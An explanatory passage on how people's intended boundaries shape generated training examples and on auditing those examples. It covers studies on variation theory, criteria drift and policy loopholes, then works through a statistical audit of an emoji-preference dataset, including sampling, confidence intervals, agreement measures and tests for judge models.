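4. Filters discard broken sentences, sentences that no longer fit the pattern, and sentences that GPT-4o, now acting as judge, doesn't place under the new label alone.

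"The food was cheap" would pass. It fits the pattern for products but is about price, so it shows that the pattern is too broad.

The table gives F1 scores for BERT, a small older model, on reviews from the website Yelp:

| Labelled reviews | Random reviews only | With ordinary generated examples | With variation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
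| 120 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 170 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The method helped greatly at first, but its advantage disappeared by the end. On a collection of requests to a voice assistant, ordinary generated examples had already overtaken it at 70 labels. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest the generated examples eventually repeat patterns the model has already seen, and recommend returning to real data at that point.

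Much of the early gain depended on the filters. Without them, the score at 15 labelled reviews was 0.12 instead of 0.39. One reason may be that the rewriting often added a topic without removing the old one, and a review about both food and price is a poor negative example for "products". The judge found the new topic in 98% of the rewritten Yelp reviews, but the old topic was gone from only 45%.

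This experiment had no human participants. It used the datasets' existing labels in place of a user's answers, and GPT-4o checked the labels of the generated examples.

### Eighteen people label the variations

In a follow-up study, *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024) built a tool called Mocha that showed people the generated examples. Eighteen participants used it to label Yelp reviews or sentences from tales. They shared a list of labels but could interpret them as they liked. Agreement between participants was only moderate for the emotions in the tales (kappa = 0.41) and higher for the reviews (kappa = 0.67).

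For each person, the researchers trained one model on the real examples alone and another on both the real and generated examples, then scored both models against that person's final labels. The model trained with generated examples did better for 16 of the 18 people, and the average F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The gain may be overstated because the scoring data appears to include the generated examples.

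One participant's session shows how the variations can help. The model had learned to treat the word "sister" as a sign of fear, because the few fearful sentences labelled so far happened to contain it. The participant then labelled generated sentences that kept the word "sister" but expressed other emotions. After that, the model stopped relying on "sister" and relied on words like "frighten" instead. Human-written edits to film reviews corrected a model's reliance on the word "horror" in the same way.

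The variations also changed how some people labelled. One participant had marked a sentence as being about service, but after labelling variations of it, they went back and added "product", reasoning that for a business such as a doctor's office, the service is the product. They seem to have worked out what the label meant to them. Another participant labelled a generated sentence as both sad and fearful because it resembled an earlier fearful one, and said that without this context they would "probably just label it as only sad".

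### When the person hasn't decided yet

People often revise their standards while applying them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for checking a model's output. The model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, excluding hashtags. The professionals graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

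As they graded, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people first required every item on the list to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

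Two participants intended different boundaries with the same rule about hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike on the list at all, while the other wanted it listed without the hashtag symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. The first had worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs. A third participant, unsure about the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

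This study used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A better model would make fewer mistakes for people to react to, but it still wouldn't be clear what each person meant by the rule about hashtags.

### Questions that people can't answer reliably

An efficient way to find a boundary is to take one case on each side, ask about a case halfway between them, and repeat with the half that must contain the boundary. If the two cases start a distance *D* apart, *k* questions locate the boundary to within *D*/2*ᵏ*, so ten questions reduce the distance about a thousandfold. But each question is harder than the last, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half.

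Baum and Lang first tested a method of learning from queries on artificial networks, where the target network could classify any input exactly. When they tried it on handwritten digits in 1992, with people answering the queries, it failed. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the program typically generated a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent.

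Angluin and colleagues proposed allowing "I don't know" as an answer. They proved that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a type of rule despite a limited number of wrong answers, then an algorithm can also learn it with the same limit on "I don't know" answers. This is because a program can replace each "I don't know" with a guess, which at worst is wrong. So in their model, admitting uncertainty is never worse for learning than guessing. Whether the converse of their result holds was an open question.

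In one version of the model, the learned rule may classify the "I don't know" cases either way, because nobody cares what a blur between a 5 and a 7 is called. The same is true of some generated texts, such as the baseball report whose pitcher "struck out 14 deals". But a person may well need to send an email to both their boss and a friend, and they will care whether it contains emojis. If they answer "I don't know" for that email, it would be a mistake to let the trained model decide. Their answer is a reason to let them think about the case or give them more detail.

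### When the gap is in the instruction

If a person hasn't decided a case, their sentence can't settle it, and a test that allows only one answer will count reasonable behaviour as an error. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined this problem in the written policies of a benchmark for customer-service agents. Cao searched the policies for passages that support more than one reasonable action, then checked whether these explained failures by three models. Cao found 17 such loopholes, 15 in an airline's policy and two in a shop's.

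Cao sorts them into five types. The emoji preference could have all of them, although two of the examples below need a second preference:

| Type of loophole | What is missing | Example for the emoji preference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The rules don't mention the situation | A chat message to the boss |
| Silent on an edge case | A rule covers the subject but not this detail | An email to the boss and a friend together |
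| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite answers | The person also wants replies to match the sender's style, and the boss uses emojis |
| Implicit precondition | A rule relies on an undefined idea | The person has two managers, and it isn't clear which is "my boss" |
| Compositional ambiguity | It isn't clear whether two permitted steps may follow each other | The person allows emojis in emails to friends, then forwards one to the boss |

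One clause in the airline's policy lets agents offer compensation after confirming the facts "and changing or cancelling" the booking. It is unclear whether a customer who keeps the booking can also receive compensation. Under the benchmark's answer key they can, but the models nearly always treated a change or cancellation as required, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 runs across two tasks.

Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Models completed 37% of their runs on these tasks and 51% on the others. This gap exaggerates the effect of loopholes because Cao looked for them only in tasks that some model had failed, so any task that every model always passed was counted among the others. The differences between models are better evidence. GPT-5 was the best of the three models on the other tasks, but its completion rate was 32 percentage points lower on the seven, compared with a drop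 of about five points for each of the other two. If the seven tasks were just harder, the strongest model would probably not have had the largest drop. However, each model had only 28 runs on these tasks.

The two loopholes in the shop's policy caused no failures because the ordering software blocked the actions they would have allowed. A preference about writing style has few such safeguards.

A later version of the benchmark changed all seven tasks but kept the policy's wording. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer with a basic ticket may upgrade it to change the flight, and the revision allows this in one task and forbids it in the other. Someone who corrects generated examples one at a time could easily be inconsistent in the same way, by allowing emojis in one chat message to the boss and removing them from the next. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy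 itself. For the emoji preference, adding "this includes chat" would settle the question for every chat message.

### Clarified or led?

These studies can be interpreted in two ways. The person may already have an intention, which generated examples can distort, or may have only a rough idea, which the examples help them turn into a boundary.

The second reading fits the person who accepted a .edu address, since their judgment of an actual case seems a better guide to what they wanted than the rule they had written. It also fits the participant who realised what they meant about Nike. The first reading fits the person who labelled a sad sentence "fearful" because of the sentence before it. It also fits a finding from *Elicitive User Interfaces*, in which Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people finished, model-generated app screens. The participants suggested 332 changes when asked,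 so the examples did bring out preferences. But one said of a finished screen that "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it", and that nothing better came to mind. Another said that a plain sketch would have seemed easier to change.

Some cases fit both readings. The two people who stopped requiring every item to be a proper noun may have realised that their rule was too strict, or may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. Showing them outputs from a model that lists only proper nouns would help to tell which. If they then went back to the strict rule, they had probably relaxed it because of GPT-3.5's mistakes.

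Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after a GATE conversation with the share who did after writing a prompt, and found no clear difference. This suggests that the conversations didn't shift everyone in the same direction. But GPT-4 asked each person different questions, which could have led some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the averages. Participants could also look back at their conversation while labelling the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to ignore it where it didn't match their intuition, but couldn't check whether they did.

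A stronger test, which none of the studies above ran, would show different examples to randomly chosen groups. Suppose 60% of people who have seen no examples say the emoji preference covers chat. One group then sees chat messages to the boss with the emojis removed, and another sees the same messages with the emojis kept. Both groups label new chat messages. If 85% of the first group and 45% of the second say the preference applies, the examples swayed answers by up to 40 percentage points. If the figure is 75% in both groups, people changed their minds in the same direction whichever version they saw, perhaps because reading a chat message to the boss reminded them how formal they like to be.

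Agreement between the groups wouldn't settle the matter completely, because the choice of cases can influence people just as the labels can. Someone who sees ten chat messages and no joint emails may decide that the boundary depends on the medium. The groups should therefore also see different selections of cases. Researchers could test whether the change lasts by asking again a few weeks later, without the examples, but they would need to know how often people contradict themselves anyway.

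Another test is whether a person's reasons carry over to new kinds of cases. Someone who has worked out that emojis look unprofessional to a superior should be able to apply this to a card for the boss's birthday. If another person given only the reason can predict how the first person labels such cases, the examples probably helped the first person clarify their thinking. If the new labels follow only the surface features of the examples, the examples more likely led the person to their answers.

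If the order or choice of cases a person sees changes where they draw the boundary, they don't have a single intended boundary yet. A developer can show them both versions of the chat message side by side and ask which they want and why. If they still can't choose, "undecided" is a more accurate label than either answer.

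## How to audit generated examples against human judgments

Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated examples of the emoji preference and can consult the person who stated it. The person won't label all 1,000, so the developer has to learn as much as possible from a few hundred judgments. The procedure below has seven steps, some better supported than others. No one appears to have run the whole procedure on one person's preference.

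| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The person writes boundary cases before seeing generated ones | Inference from studies of how examples influence people |
| 2. The developer groups the examples by closeness to the boundary and samples each group | Standard statistics, used in published audits |
| 3. The person labels the sample without seeing the generator's labels | Direct experimental evidence |
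| 4. The person labels some examples again later | Used in published studies, but rarely |
| 5. The developer scores pairs as well as single examples | Standard for test sets, an inference for training data |
| 6. The developer finds the cause of each disagreement and repairs it | Mostly inference |
| 7. The developer tests the trained model on cases that people wrote | Common for other tasks, an inference for preferences |

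### Cases the person writes first

The person first writes and labels 20 requests that a model might get wrong, such as a chat message to the boss, a card for the boss's birthday, and an email to a friend with the boss copied in. They do this before reading any generated examples, because finished examples can narrow what people think of, as one of Kim and colleagues' participants noticed with app screens.

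The developer randomly sets aside ten of these cases for the final test and looks for generated examples similar to the other ten. If none of the 1,000 examples has the boss copied in, that is a coverage gap. Finding a match for all ten wouldn't prove that there are no gaps, because the person may have overlooked cases that are also missing from the generated examples. The person's sent messages from the past month are a useful second source of cases, since they may include recipients and media that nobody thought to list.

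### Sampling each group

A simple program can sort the emoji examples by recipient and medium. Suppose 700 are clear, such as plain emails to the boss and poems. Another 200 are near the boundary, such as emails to colleagues or emails to friends about the boss. The last 100 are doubtful, such as chat messages to the boss and joint emails.

If another preference lacks such features, the developer could instead sort examples into groups by a model's confidence in each label. Models are often overconfident, but Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this doesn't bias the estimate as long as the developer knows the size of each group and samples at random within it. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise.

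The person labels 50 examples from each group:

| Group | Examples | Errors among 50 | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Near | 200 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| Doubtful | 100 | 15 | 30% | 19.1% to 43.8% |

The person rejected 20 of 150 labels, or 13%, but this overstates the error rate because a third of the sample came from the smallest group. Weighting each group by its share of the examples gives

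0.7 × 0% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 5%

About 50 of the 1,000 labels are therefore wrong, and about 30 of those are in the doubtful group. A simple random sample of 150 would contain only about 15 doubtful examples, with four or five errors among them. Four or five errors are probably too few to show that most of the errors involve chat.

### How certain the rates are

The simplest way to put an interval around an error rate *p* from *n* examples is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With no errors this gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although 50 correct labels can't prove that the other 650 are correct. The table uses the *Wilson interval*, which avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors:

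[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Zhang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 363 of 400 condition labels, for which the formula gives an interval from 87.5% to 93.2%. This interval accounts only for chance in the selection of the 400 pairs. It would be just as narrow if all three reviewers had misread the rules in the same way.

Besides this random sample, Zhang and colleagues reviewed another 400 pairs, chosen to cover every group of related cases and the kinds of edit most likely to go wrong. They used this review to find errors, not to estimate an error rate. This kind of search is worthwhile, but its results shouldn't be mixed with those from the random sample.

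In the emoji example, the clear group is the largest source of uncertainty. Its interval extends to 7.1%, or about 50 wrong labels among 700, which is as many as the estimate for the whole set. The overall error rate could therefore be close to 10%. It is also unsafe to skip a group because nothing in it looks suspicious. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) describes an audit of speaker labels in lessons that included stretches where the automatic system and the reference transcript agreed. Where both had labelled the speaker a student, the transcript was wrong 56.5% of the time.

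Equal samples can also be an inefficient way to estimate the overall rate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 human checks, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. The reason is in the formula for the variance of the weighted estimate:

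variance = Σ *w*² (1 − *n*/*N*) *S*²/*n*

For each group, *w* is its share of all examples, *N* is its size, *n* is the number checked, and *S*² is the variance of its labels' correctness. In the emoji example, the same uncertainty about a group's rate counts 49 times as much for the clear group as for the doubtful group, because the share is squared.

The estimate is most precise when each group gets checks in proportion to *N* × *S*. If the true error rates were 2%, 10% and 30%, the best division of 150 checks would be about 72, 44 and 34. A small pilot can give a rough idea of the rates beforehand. Equal samples still make sense when the main aim is to learn what goes wrong near the boundary.

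### Labelling blind, and labelling twice

The person should see the requests in random order, without the generator's labels or explanations. Seeing the labels could sway their answers, as suggestions did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a model surveyed 19,405 research records, and a reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the model's labels or reasons. The errors the reviewer found led the researchers to reduce one of the model's main counts by more than half.

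The person can answer "applies", "does not apply" or "unclear". They should give a reason for "unclear", because a request that doesn't say who will receive the email needs a different fix from one the person hasn't made up their mind about. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers similarly distinguished evidence that leaves a condition unknown from cases they couldn't settle themselves. If 15 of the 50 doubtful examples are errors and the person marks five more "unclear", the error rate is 30% if none of those five counts as an error and 40% if all do. The developer should report both figures.

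A week or two later, the person labels 30 of the doubtful examples again, in a new order. This takes little time but is unusual. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. In one exception, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again much later with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical answers to check that people were paying attention. A plain email to the boss could serve as that check here.

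The repeats limit how much of the disagreement the developer can blame on the generator. Suppose the person changes six of the 30 labels, or 20%. If these are random slips, and each labelling has a probability *e* of a slip, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.20, so *e* is about 0.11. The observed error rate of 30% mixes the person's slips with the generator's real errors, whose rate is *d*:

0.30 = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*

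This gives *d* ≈ 0.24, so the generator is wrong about 24% of the time instead of 30%. The correction is rough because the interval for six changes in 30 is 9.5% to 37%, which puts *d* anywhere between 10% and 28%.

If all six changed labels are on chat messages and went from "applies" to "does not apply", the person has probably revised their standard rather than made mistakes. Shankar and colleagues saw this criteria drift in their participants. In that case, the person should label all the sampled chat messages again.

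### When agreement is misleading

The person and the generator agree on 35 of the 50 doubtful examples, or 70%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Lu and colleagues used, corrects for this. Suppose all 15 errors are chat messages that the generator labelled "applies". The generator used that label for 30 of the 50 examples and the person for 15. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with probability

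0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.44.

Lu and colleagues' audit showed that kappa is not very informative when nearly every label is the same. In *ragR* (2026), a study of software for answering questions from documents, one annotator judged all 30 statements to be supported and another judged 29 supported. They agreed 96.7% of the time, but kappa was 0 because it counts only agreement beyond chance. If one annotator marks every statement as supported, chance agreement and actual agreement both equal the share that the other annotator marks as supported, so none of the agreement is beyond chance.

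*ragR* also uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes answers. AC1 would be about 0.97 for these 30 statements. That is closer to what most readers would expect, but neither number shows whether the annotators could recognise an unsupported statement. The remedy is to report the counts for each label and to sample more examples of the rare label, as the emoji audit does by checking so many doubtful examples.

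### Scoring pairs and finding causes

The developer next looks up the partner of each doubtful example. The partner of a chat message to the boss might be a chat message to a friend. The person labels the partners too, mixed in with other examples so the two halves of a pair don't appear together. If all 50 partners have the right label, then 85 of the 100 labels are right, but only 35 of the 50 pairs have two right labels.

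The developer then compares the texts within those 35 pairs and finds that in ten of them the subject changed along with the recipient. That leaves only 25 pairs, half of all the pairs, that have correct labels and differ only in the recipient. A developer who checked only individual labels would see 85% correct, which would look fairly good.

Correcting a label may not be enough to fix a pair. If the person allows emojis in chat, both the message to the boss and the one to the friend belong under "does not apply", so the corrected pair no longer shows a boundary. The message to the boss needs a new partner, such as an email to the boss with the same content.

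Each problem needs a repair that fits its cause:

| What the developer finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The person rejects "applies" for chat messages | Add "this doesn't include chat" to the stated preference, then relabel every chat message |
| All the clear negatives are emails to family | Generate emails to clients, colleagues and the boss's assistant, and ask the person about them |
| No example has the boss copied in | Add the person's own case and generate variations of it |
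| Emails to the boss are about deadlines, and emails to friends are about parties | Generate each subject for both recipients |
| The person hasn't decided about joint emails | Show both versions and ask for a reason, or keep these cases out of the training data |

The developer should search the whole set for each cause of wrong labels. The audit found 20 wrong labels, but the whole set contains an estimated 50, so correcting only those 20 would leave about 30. When a targeted review by Zhang and colleagues found evidence attached to the wrong condition, they removed all the other edits built on the same mistake.

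After the repairs, the developer draws a new random sample. The old sample no longer represents the whole set, because its errors are the most likely to have been fixed.

### Testing the trained model

The final test uses 60 cases written by people, because generated cases would repeat any misreading that the audit missed. They include the ten that the person set aside, some from colleagues, and some real requests. The person labels the new cases before seeing the model's answers. The set should include ordinary emails to friends, to check whether training has extended the preference to them.

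A perfect score on 60 cases rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 5%. A model with a true error rate of 5% would get all 60 right with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This limit applies to requests like those in the test. If people wrote mostly difficult cases, the error rate on everyday requests is probably lower.

Any failure is a reason to recheck the examples. For example, the model might remove emojis from an email to a friend with the boss copied in. If the training data contains correct examples of that kind, the cause may be that there are too few of them, or it may be the training method. The audit alone can't identify either cause.

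### When a judge model may replace a person

The developer may want a judge model to check the examples the person didn't label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can stand in for human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's labels, and the model's, with those of the remaining people.

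Two figures come out of each comparison. *ρ*(model) is the share of examples on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and *ρ*(person) is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats the person if a statistical test supports

*ρ*(model) > *ρ*(person) − *ε*

The allowance *ε* reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once. They tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. With simple prompts, almost all passed on four datasets and none passed on two others.

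The standard test suits labels on which a group should agree, but Calderon and colleagues' single-expert version is a better fit for one person's preference. The person who dislikes emojis is the expert, and the model and three coworkers who have read only the sentence try to predict that person's labels. The model passes if it predicts them about as well as the coworkers do. A bad model can pass if the coworkers also predict badly, so the developer should also report how often the model and each coworker were right.

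The test has another weakness when most labels are correct. Suppose 95% of the generated labels are right, and the judge model approves every label. A colleague approves 90% of the right labels and rejects half of the wrong ones. The colleague does better than the judge on only 2.5% of the examples, the wrong labels they caught. The judge does better on 9.5%, the right labels that the colleague rejected:

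| | Judge that approves everything | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person | 95% | 88% |
| Rejected labels caught (recall) | 0% | 50% |
| *ρ*, all examples equal | 0.975 | 0.905 |
| *ρ*, right and wrong labels weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The judge wins the ordinary comparison even though it caught no errors. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass by always giving the most common answer, and they propose weighting each example by how rare its correct label is. The judge loses the comparison when right and wrong labels are given equal weight.

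For this reason, a developer should always report both overall agreement and recall on the labels the person rejected. Tang and Qu's judge models also had high agreement but low recall on English grammar. Measuring recall precisely takes many rejected labels, though. The emoji audit found 20, and if a judge caught ten of them, the interval for its recall would run from about 30% to 70%.

### What the audit costs

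The person labels 150 sampled examples, 50 partners, 30 repeats and 50 new test cases. At 15 seconds each, that takes about 70 minutes. Writing the first 20 cases takes another 20 to 60 minutes if each needs one to three minutes, the time Gardner and colleagues reported for most of their edits. The total is roughly two hours, plus the developer's time.

Two hours may be reasonable for auditing a company's rule about client emails, but few people would spend that long on their own use of emojis. A shorter audit could skip the rates and ask one question about each doubtful kind of case: chat, joint emails, and messages that the assistant will forward. The answer about chat would settle all 15 errors in the example. But the developer wouldn't know how many labels were wrong, and would miss any problem outside the listed kinds.

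A judge model doesn't necessarily save human labels either, because the developer needs human labels to measure the judge's own errors. Choi and colleagues compared the number of labels needed for a direct human audit with the number needed to correct a judge's estimate to the same precision:

ratio = *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*s* − *a*)² / [ *θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*a*(1 − *a*)) ]²

Here *θ* is the share of good items, *s* is the share of good items that the judge accepts, and *a* is the share of bad items that it accepts. The judge saves human labels only if the ratio is above 1. The ratio was above 1 for six of the 56 tested combinations of a model and a judge on text exam questions, and for none of the 56 on exam questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet the ratio was 0.25, so using this judge would take four times as many human labels as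 having people check the answers directly.

If *θ* = 0.95 for the emoji examples and the judge accepts 95% of the right labels and half of the wrong ones, the ratio is about 0.18, so using the judge would require more than five times as many human labels. The formula also overstates the judge's usefulness because it assumes that the judge's decisions are unlimited and free.

These results concern estimates of an overall rate, but a judge can still be useful for finding individual errors or for checking part of the set. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), varying the amount of human review between groups saves the most when the model predicts human ratings well in a large group and poorly elsewhere. The emoji set might fit this description, so a judge could check most of the 700 clear examples while the person concentrates on the other 300. A judge's reliability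 on clear examples of a personal preference is untested, so the person would still have to check some of those examples.

### Preferences that a group holds

A team that shares an assistant might adopt the rule "No emojis in messages to managers". Suppose seven of its ten members think the rule covers comments in a shared document, and three don't. If the audit uses the majority's labels, a generator that labels these comments as covered is scored as correct, even though it is wrong for three members. The developer should compare the generated labels with each member's labels before taking any vote.

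Some of the disagreement may disappear once its causes are checked. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that low agreement can come from vague instructions or too little training as well as from real differences of opinion. If two members hadn't realised that managers receive the comments by email, telling them might resolve the disagreement.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the alternative annotator test to groups in which different people label different examples. A program repeatedly draws a sample of examples with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of people. The model passes if the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a tenth of the disagreement among the people. For example, if their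 alpha is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and the permitted loss is 0.04.

About 100 examples are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. They also checked the test on pictures with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test can't detect errors that the people and the model share.

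A model can pass when all annotators' labels are pooled and still fail for some groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues used a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled labels, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Requiring a pass in every group is demanding, and a failure doesn't prove that a model ignores that group's view. In the simulations, a model that was better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 examples. If 13 such tests were independent, it would pass them all only 19% of the time. All three models failed in the same group, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they were tested against the same annotators' labels, so an unusual sample could have affected them all.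 More labels from that group would help settle whether the failures were due to chance.

Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test for developers who don't know which groups people belong to. In this version, a model also fails if it makes the labels noticeably more uniform than people's own. This could detect a judge that raises agreement on document comments by always siding with the seven team members.

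Even a perfect audit can't show which member's boundary to use. If the assistant can identify whose comment it is writing, it can follow that member's boundary, and the developer can audit each member's boundary separately. If the whole team signs a comment, the members have to agree on a rule.
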